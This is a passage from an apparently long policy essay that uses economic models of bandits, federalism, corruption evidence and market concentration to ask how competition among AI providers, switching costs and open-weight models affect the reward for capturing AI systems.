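Thompson then considers a single AI with no rivals, which people cannot flee. It can either steal everything or "tax" people, leaving them enough to make further work worthwhile. If it steals, they produce less in future, so its later income again falls to $s$. The condition for restraint is the same as before, $\delta(S-s) \ge S-T$. With the same numbers, the AI again needs a patience of at least 0.5.

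This version builds on *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), in which Olson explains why villagers in 1920s China preferred a warlord who robbed them continually to bandits who robbed them and left. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next one would take it. The warlord expects to keep taking from the same villagers, so he gains when they produce more. Olson calls this an *encompassing interest*. It gives the warlord a reason to leave his subjects enough that they keep working, and to protect them from other thieves. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he will keep spending on public goods until the last dollar spent raises that income by three dollars.

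His subjects are better off than they would be among roving bandits, but he still takes as much as he can. He raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. Olson also points out that a ruler who expects to last only a year will seize any property worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. A secure monopolist may therefore treat people better than an insecure one.

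### What competition adds

Since the two conditions are identical, the formula alone is no reason to prefer competing AIs to a single one. But after a theft, people under a monopolist suffer the full loss in every later period, while people with rival AIs suffer it once and a smaller loss in each period after that, because the AI they flee to takes less. So in the model, having somewhere to flee matters most when the local AI is too impatient to hold back.

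But Thompson assumes that the rival takes less. In a footnote he gives possible reasons: it might need little zinc, for example, or be more benevolent. He writes that the AIs would compete by offering to take less from people, but in the mathematics the rival makes no offer and its take is a fixed number. He also does not derive a lower $T$ from the presence of rivals.

A small example shows what it would take to derive one. Suppose two captured systems have 100 users each, and switching would cost a user the equivalent of 5 dollars a month. If her system takes $t$ from her each month, the rival takes $r$, and switching costs $c$, she stays as long as

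$$t \le r + c.$$

If the rival takes nothing, her controller can take at most 5. If the rival takes 20, her controller can take 25, so the freedom to leave protects her very little.

Greedy rivals help a user only if they want each other's users. When two controllers with 100 users each take 20 dollars a month per user, one of them can cut his take to just under 15, which more than makes up for the 5-dollar switching cost. He then attracts all the other's users and collects nearly 3,000 dollars a month instead of 2,000. When both take 8, he would have to go below 3 and would collect less than 600 instead of 800, so he doesn't cut his take. Undercutting is profitable only if both are taking more than 10, twice the switching cost.

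The limit is tighter if a controller can offer newcomers special terms while still taking the full amount from his existing users. He then gains by luring away the other controller's users whenever that controller takes more than 5, the amount they lose by switching, so competition pushes the take down to that amount. The claim that a controller can take no more than people would lose by switching therefore holds only if a rival is willing to make such an offer.

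Thompson's argument also depends on people producing something the AI wants. He expects this to continue even if the AI is better at everything, because its time would be better spent on other work. But if AI systems did most of the work and a captor owned the output, he would lose little when people left or stopped producing, and neither competition nor an encompassing interest would restrain him much.

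### When every system has to agree

Roving bandits compete, and their victims would be better off with a monopolist. In *Corruption*, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) showed how the same can happen with officials who sell permits. It depends on whether people need every permit or the permits are substitutes, so that any one will do. In *Corruption Lecture*, Olken describes truck drivers in the Indonesian province of Aceh who had to pay at each of a string of checkpoints to finish a trip.

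Suppose 100 people want to open a business, and $100-P$ of them will still do so if each must pay a total of $P$ dollars. A single controller collects $P(100-P)$ dollars, which is largest when $P$ is 50. Fifty people then pay, and the controller collects 2,500 dollars.

Now suppose that people need approval from two AI systems with different controllers, who charge $p_1$ and $p_2$. The first controller chooses $p_1$ to make

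$$p_1(100-p_1-p_2)$$

as large as possible, and does best with $p_1 = (100-p_2)/2$. The second does the same, so each charges 33.3. The total charge rises to 66.7, only 33 people open a business, and the controllers together take 2,222, less than the single controller took. When one of them raises his charge, some of the people he drives away would have paid the other, and he ignores that loss. With $n$ controllers the total charge is $100n/(n+1)$, which follows from Olken's general formula.

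If approval from either system is enough, the result reverses. Two controllers who compete on price undercut each other until the charge reaches zero. Competition is milder if each controller instead chooses how many people to approve, and the charge settles at what those people will pay. With $n$ controllers, the charge is then $100/(n+1)$.

| Arrangement | Total charge | People served | Total taken |
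|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Two, both needed | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| Two, either will do | 33.3 | 66.7 | 2,222 |
| Five, all needed | 83.3 | 16.7 | 1,389 |
| Five, any one will do | 16.7 | 83.3 | 1,389 |

*Charges in dollars. Where any one system will do, the figures assume the milder form of competition.*

The total taken is the same whether people need both systems or only one of the two, even though one arrangement serves twice as many people as the other at half the charge. Judging the split only by the total taken would therefore make the two arrangements seem to work equally well.

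Splitting Max lets a baker leave one system for another only if each system could handle her whole application. If Max is split by function, with one system for planning permission, another for bank credit and a third for food safety, she has to satisfy all three.

### How easily do people leave an AI system?

Many people who use AI assistants already use more than one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people and found that 82.4 per cent had used two or more models in the past six months and 52.9 per cent three or more. About 31 per cent of users of Anthropic's Claude had switched to it from another main model, and 18 of the 21 people who had switched to Google's Gemini came from OpenAI's ChatGPT. The respondents knew more about technology than most people, so the general public may well switch less.

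Having several assistants does not prove that people could easily give up any one of them. A person might try a second for fun but keep all her serious work on the first. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) therefore distinguishes trying an assistant from dividing tasks among more than one. People may also stay with one assistant because it is better, which would give its controller an advantage similar to that of Brennan and Buchanan's seaside town.

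An assistant's memory of its users gives them a reason to stay with it. One user interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for his hobbies because its memory already included his love of birds, and he did not want to teach another model about himself. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that switching will become harder as assistants store years of personal history, and that the difficulty will become emotional as well as practical. The paper offers this as a proposition, without measurements, but the Gemini user's account is consistent with it.

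Switching language model providers can raise a customer's bill. A model has to process a long history before responding to it, so providers keep a processed copy (a cache) and charge less when the customer sends the same text again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the charges for identical histories at a provider that had a cache and a new one that did not. The new provider charged about 13 times as much for 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and about 26 times as much for 200,000.

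When neither provider had a cache, however, the new one was 44 to 47 per cent cheaper, and it built its own cache after the first request. A customer who moves once and stays would therefore pay the extra cost roughly once, while one who moves back and forth could pay it repeatedly. A company also has to rebuild whatever it has attached to the old model. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that businesses building on large models complain of high switching costs, though it gives no figure.

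AI might also make leaving easier. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) argues that users could move their data between providers, or keep it at home and run an open model there. It treats the cost and nuisance of exporting data as engineering problems that people are already solving. If the paper is correct, a legal right to take one's history in a form that other systems can read would lower how much a captor could take. This right would do little to help a company that had built its work around one model's quirks.

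Users also have to notice that something is wrong. Tiebout remarked that a town's costs are on public record, so residents can easily compare them with those of a neighbouring town. A change in an AI system's objective is much harder to see. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* finds that when people who say they care about privacy fail to protect it, ignorance of a platform's policy on training with their data explains this better than indifference does. People who miss a published policy will probably also miss a slight bias in pension advice.

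The informed minority who compare AI providers may not protect everyone else either. A town gives all its residents roughly the same streets and police, but an AI provider can treat each user differently. A captor might therefore identify these informed users, serve them well, and take more from the rest.

### People who did not choose the system

Employers choose the software that reads job applications, and only they can switch to another. Suppose a professional association captures the software and makes it favour the association's members. Employers will switch if the people they hire are noticeably worse, but they have little reason to if the software only prefers members over equally good candidates. An applicant can try another employer, but that employer may use the same software. Competition protects applicants only so far as their interests match the employer's. The same is true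 for tenants whose landlords use AI to screen applicants and patients whose insurers use it to review claims.

People outside the transaction are in a similar position. Tiebout had to assume that towns did not affect one another. When he relaxed that assumption, he noted that bad policing in one town harms the next, and he thought large effects of this kind might require some form of integration. Thompson suggests that people could pay an AI to stop harming them if the deal were cheap enough to make and enforce, but the million people downstream from the fertiliser plant would find such a deal hard to arrange.

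The freedom to leave can even make it harder to protect outsiders. Brennan and Buchanan consider a public good that benefits the whole country, whichever local government pays for it. If moving is free, any government that taxes its residents to provide the good loses them all to governments that don't, so no government provides it. AI providers that charged users for preventing harm to outsiders could lose them in the same way.

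Brennan and Buchanan thought that people might still prefer going without a public good to having a central government provide it and overcharge for it. Suppose the good is worth 100 million dollars to the public and costs 60 million. Without it, people forgo a net gain of 40 million, so they are better off going without only if a captured central government would take more than 40 million on top of the cost.

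## Has dividing government reduced capture in practice?

Governments have divided power for centuries, with mixed results. Countries where states and towns do more of the public spending tend to be less corrupt, but countries with more layers of government tend to have more bribery. It isn't clear that the division of power causes either pattern. Most of the studies measure corruption, which is only one kind of capture. A manufacturer who legally persuades a ministry to accept a low estimate of the harm from fertiliser would not show up in a survey about bribes.

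### Local spending

The best-known evidence in favour of dividing government is Fisman and Gatti's *Decentralization and Corruption*, a working paper published in a journal in 2002. They compared 57 countries, using averages for 1980 to 1995. They measured decentralisation by the share of government spending that passed through states and towns, which averaged about 20 per cent. For corruption they used a consultancy's ratings of how likely officials were to demand bribes, rescaled to run from 0 (least corrupt) to 1.

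After Fisman and Gatti allowed for income, population and civil liberties, countries with a local share 14 percentage points higher had corruption scores about 0.09 lower on average. Fourteen points is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the countries typically differ. The difference in corruption was moderate, about 40 per cent of a standard deviation. When they instead measured corruption using German exporters' estimates of how many deals involved kickbacks, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

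Corruption might also cause centralisation rather than result from it, since a minister who lives off bribes has good reason to keep spending in the capital. Fisman and Gatti tried to address this by predicting each country's decentralisation from the origin of its legal system, which today's ministers did not choose. States and towns did 12 per cent of government spending in countries with French legal origins and 21 per cent in those with British ones. When Fisman and Gatti used only these predicted differences, the estimated effect of decentralisation on corruption grew by about two-thirds. But this method works only if legal origin has no other influence on corruption, and it may well affect corruption in other ways, such as through how well the courts protect property.

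Local governments' share of public spending is also a poor measure of competition between governments. A town may spend its money exactly as the national government directs, and a country with five large provinces can have the same local share as one with five hundred towns.

### More layers, more bribes

The people who produce corruption ratings may also be guessing. In a survey of managers around 2000, about 27 per cent in both France and Brazil said that firms like theirs frequently had to pay bribes, yet the World Bank's index put France among the least corrupt countries and Brazil well behind it. Fan, Lin and Treisman (2008), in *Political decentralization and corruption*, suspect that experts infer a country's level of corruption from institutions they believe cause it. If so, a study linking those institutions to corruption ratings might only reproduce the experts' beliefs.

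They therefore used the managers' own answers, from about 6,700 firms in 67 countries. They also counted each country's tiers of government, from one in Singapore to six in Uganda. Each extra tier made a manager 2.6 percentage points more likely to say that firms like his always had to pay, and 6.7 points less likely to say that they never did. These are large effects, since only about 9 per cent of managers answered "always" and about a third "never".

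Shleifer and Vishny's argument about permits would predict this result if officials at every tier can hold up a business. The number of tiers had no effect on bribes to courts, so some general feature of the countries is less likely to explain the result. But the effect appeared only in the poorer half of the countries, and corrupt rulers may create extra tiers to give their allies jobs.

Fan and colleagues also tested the idea that competition between places keeps officials honest. Firms can leave a small district more easily than a large one, so where local governments make their own decisions, smaller districts should have less bribery. They found no sign of this, and among countries where local governments had a say in road building, bribery was more frequent when the districts were smaller. Local elections made no clear difference to bribery. These are rough tests, because the researchers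 had to use the average area of a district in place of the actual cost of moving, and local governments' powers under a constitution often differ from their powers in practice.

The study also reviews a 2007 paper in which Treisman found that the link between local spending and low corruption weakened once he accounted for countries' religious traditions. Some earlier studies had found that federal states seemed more corrupt than others, but that result disappeared when he added more countries.

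A larger review has since supported part of what Fisman and Gatti found. *The Distribution of Executive Power and Corruption* (Dawson, Schwenk and Xezonakis, 2025) pooled more than 1,000 estimates from 71 studies of democracies. Fiscal decentralisation, which concerns money, was associated with less corruption, while political decentralisation, which concerns the power to decide, was associated with marginally more. In an earlier version, Dawson and colleagues had put the political effect close to zero and could not explain why studies disagreed about it. Many of the results depended on which countries, years and control variables the researchers chose. Pooling also cannot remove weaknesses the studies share, such as uncertainty about causation.

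Two other studies suggest why the findings vary so much. *One Size Fits All?* argues that competition between local governments reduces corruption only if somebody, such as a free press, watches officials. *Decentralization (localization) and corruption*, which covers 182 countries, criticizes earlier research for treating all governments below the national level alike, from villages to states the size of countries.

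### Madison's objection

James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 10, a 1787 essay supporting the proposed United States constitution, that small governments are easier to capture. A small society has few competing interests, so one of them is more likely to form a majority, and its members can easily get together to oppress everyone else. His remedy was a larger society: "Extend the sphere, and you take in a greater variety of parties and interests" (quoted in Redoano, 2010, *Does Centralization Affect the Number and Size of Lobbies?*). A mining company might run a town where most people work for it, but in a national parliament it would have to contend with farmers, shipowners and other towns.

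Bardhan and Mookherjee, in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), built a model to find out when Madison would be right. In the model, two parties compete for the votes of poor, middle-income and rich people. Informed voters look at what each party would do for them, while uninformed voters respond to campaign spending. Some of the rich form a lobby, which pays for campaigns in return for favourable policies.

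To win, each party gives more weight to people who are informed or who pay for its campaign. A poor person counts for $\alpha_p$, the share of poor people who are informed. A rich person counts for

$$\alpha_r + \ell\,\chi\,G,$$

where $\alpha_r$ is the share of rich people who are informed, $\ell$ is the share who contribute to the lobby, $\chi$ is how well campaign money wins votes, and $G$ is the party's chance of winning. The chance of winning matters because the lobby gains more from a promise by a party that is likely to take office. If every voter were informed, campaign money would win no votes, everyone would count for 1, and the lobby would get nothing.

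Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of the poor and 80 per cent of the rich are informed, campaign money has an effectiveness of 2, 40 per cent of the rich contribute, and the election is even. A rich person then counts for 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, three times a poor person's 0.4. In Madison's case, a small town where the rich all know one another, perhaps 80 per cent of them would contribute, and a rich person would count four times as much as a poor one. Local capture is also worse if voters know less about local politics than national politics, which is likely where newspapers concentrate on the capital.

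Local government can be safer from capture when the districts are otherwise alike but local events can swing each district's vote. The favoured party is then less sure of winning a local election than a national one, so the lobby has less reason to pay it. The reverse holds when half the districts are strongholds of one party and half of the other, because local results are then predictable while the national one is close. In the example, if 40 per cent of the rich contribute and a party has a 90 per cent chance of winning locally, a rich person counts for 3.8 times as much as a poor one in that party's plans.

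Dividing power can also help some places while harming others. Bardhan and Mookherjee find that when districts differ in inequality and campaign money has diminishing returns, the level of capture in a national government falls between the levels in the most and least unequal districts. Decentralisation then increases capture in the most unequal districts and reduces it in the more equal ones, a difference that a national average would hide.

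We cannot tell from the model how common each case is. Bardhan and Mookherjee cite a study of a school programme in Bangladesh by Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion, who found that local decisions about whom to help were less flawed than national ones. This is some evidence against Madison, but it comes from a single programme.

### More lobbies, less influence

Redoano asks whether centralisation leads to more lobbying. By one estimate from 2008, Brussels had about 2,500 lobbies and between 15,000 and 20,000 lobbyists, so centralising decisions in the European Union did not deter them. The figures do not show how much lobbying there would have been if each country had decided for itself.

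Her paper presents a theoretical model and has no data of its own. Two regions each contain a large moderate group and two smaller groups, one wanting much more public spending than the moderates and the other much less. Only the smaller groups lobby, and each does so if it expects to gain more than it costs to organise. When decisions are centralised, both regions must have the same policy.

If the regions are identical, centralisation changes neither the number of lobbies per region nor their effect on policy. If one region has more people outside the moderate group, the result depends on how far apart the groups' wishes are:

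| How far apart the groups are | More lobbies per region under | Policy further from what moderates want under |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly close | Decentralisation | Centralisation |
| Far apart | Centralisation | Decentralisation |

*Average outcomes in Redoano's model when the two regions differ.*

In each row, the arrangement with more lobbies distorts policy less. When both of the smaller groups organise, they push policy in opposite directions and partly cancel out, whereas a lone lobby has no opponent. Judging capture by the number of lobbyists would therefore rank the arrangements in the wrong order. The result depends on the lobbies being opponents, because five manufacturers who all wanted a low estimate of fertiliser damage would not cancel one another out.

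### When competition between governments works

In the 1990s the political scientist Barry Weingast tried to explain why some federations had encouraged economic growth while others had not. He called the successful kind *market-preserving federalism*. It requires a division of powers that the centre cannot easily undo, along with three other conditions.

- *Local authority.* Local governments must control economic policy in their own areas. If the capital sets all the rules, a firm gains nothing by moving to the next province.
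- *A common market.* The central government must stop provinces from blocking trade and movement across their borders. Otherwise a province could overcharge its firms and keep competitors out.
- *Hard budgets.* A local government that runs out of money must bear the consequences. If the centre always rescues it, it can afford to lose taxpayers, much as Nigeria's subsidised railways could afford to lose customers.

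India and the United States are both federations, but we can infer little from that about whether either meets these conditions. This may be one reason Fan and colleagues found no general effect of federal structure on bribery. They did find some support for a related idea from Weingast and his co-authors, that officials will take fewer bribes if their government keeps more of the tax from local growth. Managers were 14 percentage points more likely to say that firms never had to pay bribes in a country where local governments collect 15 per cent of national income than in one where they collect 5 per cent.

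However, the total firms paid in bribes was no lower. Bribery was also less frequent where the central government collected more tax, so giving some level of government a stake in growth may matter more than dividing government. Or causation may run the other way, because a government whose tax collectors take bribes will collect less tax.

Even when all of Weingast's conditions hold, governments can compete in harmful ways. Fan and colleagues note that a province may attract firms by offering them corrupt benefits at the central government's expense. For example, a province might help a factory owner avoid $1 million of national tax while losing only $50,000 of its own revenue. The owner then has a strong reason to move the factory there, and taxpayers in the rest of the country bear most of the loss.

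### Fighting over the common rules

Dividing power also leaves a national government to fight over. Gordon and Landa show how this can make national politics more bitter. In their model, the national government sets a minimum, such as a pollution standard, that each state may exceed but not fall below.

Suppose one state wants a standard of 3, another wants 7, and the national minimum is 5. The second state can raise its own standard to 7, but the first cannot go below 5. In the model, a state whose standard is a distance $d$ from its ideal loses $d^2/2$, so the first state loses 2 and the second loses nothing, leaving aside pollution from its neighbour. If states could not exceed the national standard, each would lose 2.

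The state with looser rules also enjoys the cleaner air that the other state's stricter rules produce, so it needs a national standard even less and wants a lower one than it would in a unitary system. Letting the states set their own rules therefore pushes them further apart on national policy. States that want little regulation prefer a federal system, but that system also gives them more reason to fight any given national standard.

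A companion paper, *Fail-Safe Federalism* (Gordon and Landa, 2015), argues that federalism works smoothly as long as the national government does little, because states that want more can provide it themselves. Its historical example is the early United States, where Congress was deadlocked over roads and canals but states built them. Conflict grows when the national government does enough to crowd out the states that want less. Both papers contain models and historical illustrations, but neither estimates how often federalism has made conflict worse.

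A country with many AI systems could face the same problem if it set a minimum standard of caution for all of them. Providers could exceed the minimum if their customers wanted more caution, but a provider whose customers wanted less would have to lobby against the standard.

### From governments to AI systems

The findings about layers of government probably carry over best to AI. They apply to people like the baker, who needs approval from several AI systems. A free press is probably needed too, because users can't object to a biased objective that nobody has noticed. Hard budgets also matter for companies, because a provider whose investors or government will cover its losses can treat users badly for longer before their departure hurts it.

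The evidence that competition between towns reduces corruption is weak, and it is less of a guide to competition between AI assistants. A family that moves to another town may need new jobs, a new house and new schools, while someone who dislikes an assistant can try another the same afternoon. Competition between assistants could therefore work much better than competition between towns. But easy switching doesn't help people who did not choose the system, and capture can also be faster with AI, because a provider can change an assistant's objective for all its users in one update. A corrupt governor has to win over or replace many officials before every office does what he wants.

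Federations also tend to stay divided. One German state cannot buy another, and if Bavaria wanted to merge with Saxony, voters, courts and politicians in both states would have years to object. A company can buy a competitor in months, or replace its own model with a copy of the competitor's. If the most successful companies combine, capture can become as valuable as it was before the planner was split. Studies of federal countries offer very little evidence about what happens then, because provinces rarely merge.

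## How concentrated is frontier AI, and does concentration enlarge the prize?

By the usual measure, the market for AI models was not highly concentrated in 2026, although one or two companies supplied some of the inputs that every developer needs. Concentration generally makes control of a system more valuable, but it is hard to tell from market shares how much more. Control can also be politically valuable even when the company makes no profit.

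### Counting the suppliers

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in percent. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, it rises to 3,400. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. United States agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

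Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each step in producing AI, from the minerals in the chips to the models.

| Step | Basis of the shares | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Activity on one routing service, 20 July 2026 | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Market research on cloud services, 2025 | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Market research on three makers, 2025 | about 57% | 4,174 |
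| Advanced packaging | Market research on TSMC, 2025 | 90% | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML is the only maker | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Gallium | National production, 2025 | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

*High-bandwidth memory is fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, packaging joins the two, and lithography machines print the circuits. Figures from Akimitsu.*

Most of these are low estimates, because Akimitsu does not square the combined share of small suppliers that his sources lump together. The packaging figure, for example, is just 90 squared. The gallium figure measures something different from the others, because China could contain many competing producers, but it is still relevant if the Chinese government decides who may export.

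The figure for AI models bears most directly on plural systems, but it is also one of the weakest. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Its users can switch models easily, so they probably use a wider variety than the general public does. The figure also measures activity rather than revenue, and a cheap model can handle many requests without earning much. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 per cent of OpenRouter activity in July 2026. Anthropic alone, however, took in 17 billion dollars in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). An index based on revenue would probably be higher than 1,150.

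Older spending figures show how much measured concentration can depend on how suppliers are counted. Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 per cent and Google 7 per cent. Those three shares contribute about 2,470 to the index. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one supplier raises the contribution to about 4,810. The second figure is more relevant to capture, because a change to OpenAI's model could reach both companies' customers.

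Evidence on capability suggests that competition has increased. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts how many developers offer the best available performance at some price. The number rose from two to eight over three years, and a model typically kept its place for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning a few large firms dominate it.

Akimitsu also counts frontier models (those at or near the highest capability available at the time) by developer and by nationality. By developer, the index was about 490 in 2025, but counting models gives one that nobody uses as much weight as ChatGPT. By nationality, it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, as the United States and China pulled ahead of other countries. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released by July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released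 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones released 68. Squaring those two percentage shares and adding them gives only about 4,000.

If governments do the capturing, the concentration of developers in two countries may matter more than their division among a dozen companies. Competition among developers would do little to stop a government that could order all those in its territory to change an AI system's objective.

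### From market shares to rent

The simplest model of a market with a few firms uses the milder form of competition from the permit example, in which each firm decides how much to sell and the price adjusts. When a firm sells more, it pushes down the price of everything it already sells, and a large firm loses more from this than a small one. Large firms therefore hold back more and earn higher margins. A firm with a share $s_i$ of the market earns a margin of

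$$\frac{P-c_i}{P} = \frac{s_i}{\varepsilon},$$

where $P$ is the price, $c_i$ is what it costs the firm to supply one more unit, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If we average the margins, counting each firm in proportion to its share, we get

$$\sum_i s_i\,\frac{s_i}{\varepsilon} = \frac{H}{\varepsilon},$$

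where $H$ is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1. With an elasticity of 2, an HHI of 1,150 gives an average margin of about 6 per cent, and a monopoly gives 50 per cent.

Suppose a month of AI service costs 9 dollars to supply, and five equal firms compete to sell it at 10 dollars, a margin of 10 per cent. If they sell 100 million subscriptions, they earn 100 million dollars a month above the cost of supply, or 20 million each. If the five merge, the monopolist charges 18 dollars, sells about 31 million subscriptions and earns 278 million. Users lose about 444 million, two and a half times the sellers' gain of 178 million, because many people give up the service.

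Splitting Max into five left total lobbying unchanged as long as the five prizes added up to the original one. Here they add up to less, because competition eliminates almost two-thirds of the monopolist's gain. If four groups competed for these earnings in Tullock's contest, they would spend 208 million on the single firm and 75 million on the five firms combined.

### Why economists distrust the formula

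The result depends heavily on how the firms compete. Two firms with an HHI of 5,000 may earn nothing if they sell the same thing and undercut each other, while five equal firms with an HHI of 2,000 can earn as much as a monopolist if they secretly agree on a price. AI companies in 2024 looked more like the first case. Korinek and Vipra wrote that the companies' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. The formula would have predicted a margin of about 24 per cent, using spending shares from the end of 2023 and counting OpenAI and Microsoft together.

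Concentration can also rise because a firm gets better at its job. In the five-firm example, suppose one firm finds a way to supply the service for 8 dollars instead of 9. It cuts its price, its share grows from 20 to 36 per cent, and the HHI rises from 2,000 to about 2,335. But the price falls from 10 dollars to 9.78, so users are better off. Akimitsu, citing the economist Carl Shapiro, says that what matters is why concentration rose, which can be judged only market by market.

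It also isn't obvious where one market ends and another begins. Akimitsu argues that each step in his chain is a separate market because buyers have no substitute. This is convincing for lithography machines but less so for AI models, since a programmer and a lonely teenager want different things from them. For a hospital that has approved only two systems, the concentration index is at least 5,000, whatever it is on OpenRouter.

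The margin also overstates the rent, because it compares the price only with the cost of serving one more customer. Developers have to pay to train the model too, and a developer that could not recover its training costs would eventually stop training models. The part of the margin that covers those costs is therefore not a rent.

### How many developers can the market support?

Training costs also limit the number of firms. In the same model, $n$ equal firms that share total sales of $R$ each earn

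$$\frac{R}{\varepsilon n^2}$$

before training costs. Suppose sales are 200 billion dollars a year and the elasticity is 2, so that each firm earns 100 billion divided by the square of the number of firms. If it costs 4 billion a year to stay at the frontier, the market can support five firms, which just break even. If the cost rises to 25 billion, it can support only two. But if sales also quadruple, there is room for four.

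Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing power for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year over 15 years, which pushes the market toward a natural monopoly, where a single firm can serve the whole market most cheaply. The market was also growing, and they could not tell whether it or the spending would grow faster. One model can also serve many industries, so a developer that has paid to train it for programmers can sell it to lawyers at little extra cost.

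They identify other advantages that large developers enjoy.

- *Data.* Companies that own search engines or social networks can train on data that others cannot get. Newcomers also find less on the open web than early developers did, and one study found that 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software.
- *Talent.* Researchers like to work where there is plenty of computing power and where other good researchers work. A newcomer has to pay them extra to move.
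- *Better tools.* A developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster. If this advantage compounds, one developer might leave the rest far behind.

On the other hand, ChatGPT users gain little when others join, unlike users of a social network. Past forecasts are also a reason for caution. In September 2023, the first draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead. Although imitation was expensive, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

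Even where many developers remain, they may be less independent than they look. Korinek and Vipra list investments by Amazon and Alphabet in Anthropic, and by Nvidia in OpenAI, Mistral and several others. Large companies can also absorb a rival without buying it, as Microsoft did in March 2024 when it hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid 650 million dollars to license its technology. The deal was not recorded as a merger, but it left one fewer independent developer whose objective a captor would have to worry about.

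### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Many companies build their products on models from developers they compete with. For example, a start-up might sell a programming assistant that runs on Claude, while Anthropic sells its own, Claude Code. Anthropic could then slow the start-up's service or keep the best features for itself, which economists call *foreclosure*.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models when such a supplier would gain by giving its rivals worse service than it gives itself. It does so if

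$$\alpha\,m\,s_U\,[(1-s_U)+s] > \frac{p\,\rho\,\eta}{q}.$$

The left side is what the supplier's own product gains from better relative service. It depends on how much of a product's quality comes from the model ($\alpha$), the supplier's profit margin on its own product ($m$), that product's market share ($s_U$), and the market share of each rival's product ($s$). The right side is the access revenue the supplier loses when rivals leave. It depends on the access price ($p$), the chance that a rival takes part ($\rho$), how strongly that chance responds to service quality ($\eta$), and the quality rivals receive ($q$).

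In an invented example, $\alpha$ is 0.6, the margin is 10, and the shares are 0.3 and 0.1, so the gain is 1.44. If the access price is 2, the chance of taking part is 0.8, the response is 0.5 and the quality is 0.8, the loss is 1 and discrimination is profitable. If rivals can switch suppliers more easily and the response doubles to 1, the loss rises to 2 and discrimination is no longer profitable. The freedom to leave can therefore protect business customers as well as users, provided that they have not built everything around one model.

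Besanson also considers a supplier that reserves its most capable model for selected partners. His example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a restricted group in April 2026. A developer might do this to keep a dangerous capability away from criminals, but the restriction can still give the chosen partners an advantage over their competitors. In his rough comparison of four companies, Google and OpenAI had the strongest incentives to foreclose rivals. Anthropic's incentives were weak in consumer products and stronger in programming tools. He based some of the inputs on judgment, so the comparison is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for establishing wrongdoing.

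### What open models do to the prize

Open-weight models work against concentration, because a company that has downloaded one can keep using it without the developer's permission. The OECD credits them with lowering the cost of entry and putting pressure on prices. It estimates that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Margins may not have fallen with prices, since the cost of running models fell too. An AI agent may also use so much more text per task that the customer's bill rises despite the lower price.

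In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that open models have turned AI into a commodity, like wheat or copper. He wrote in March 2026 that they had matched commercial models for most tasks. That was too strong as a claim about the frontier, because the best open models were still some months behind the best closed ones in December 2026.

A lag of some months matters a great deal to some people and hardly at all to others. Earlier, a user stayed with a captured system as long as it took no more from her than the rival took plus her switching cost. If her system is also better than the rival by an amount worth $a$ to her, the condition becomes

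$$t \le r + c + a.$$

Suppose the rival is an open model that takes nothing from its users, and that switching to it costs the equivalent of 5 dollars a month. A programmer who would pay an extra 30 dollars a month for the best closed model might tolerate losing up to 35 dollars a month before leaving. Someone who mostly asks for recipes might value the difference at 1 dollar a month and leave once her monthly losses passed 6 dollars. Open models therefore shrink the prize most among users who do not need a frontier model.

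Open models also protect their users if someone captures the developer. The captor can change a closed model for all its users overnight, but he cannot change copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Grogan makes this point about governments, which can keep using an open model whatever its developer decides.

Developers may stop releasing open models, though. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, note that Meta made its Llama models widely available through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in 2026 without letting people download it. They model openness mathematically as a business decision. A company that builds a product on a developer's AI model gradually learns to use it well, which makes the company reluctant to switch. But whatever the developer publishes can also help that company adapt to a competitor's model.

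When the customer learns little, the developer charges a high fee, opens its model fully and accepts that the customer will leave. When learning matters more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. When learning matters a great deal, it cuts its fee to get the customer well established and can be more open again. A law requiring full openness can backfire in that last case, because the developer no longer expects to keep the customer and raises its fee to earn what it can immediately. The harm can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with other models, which is another reason to care about switching costs.

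### Profits now and rents later

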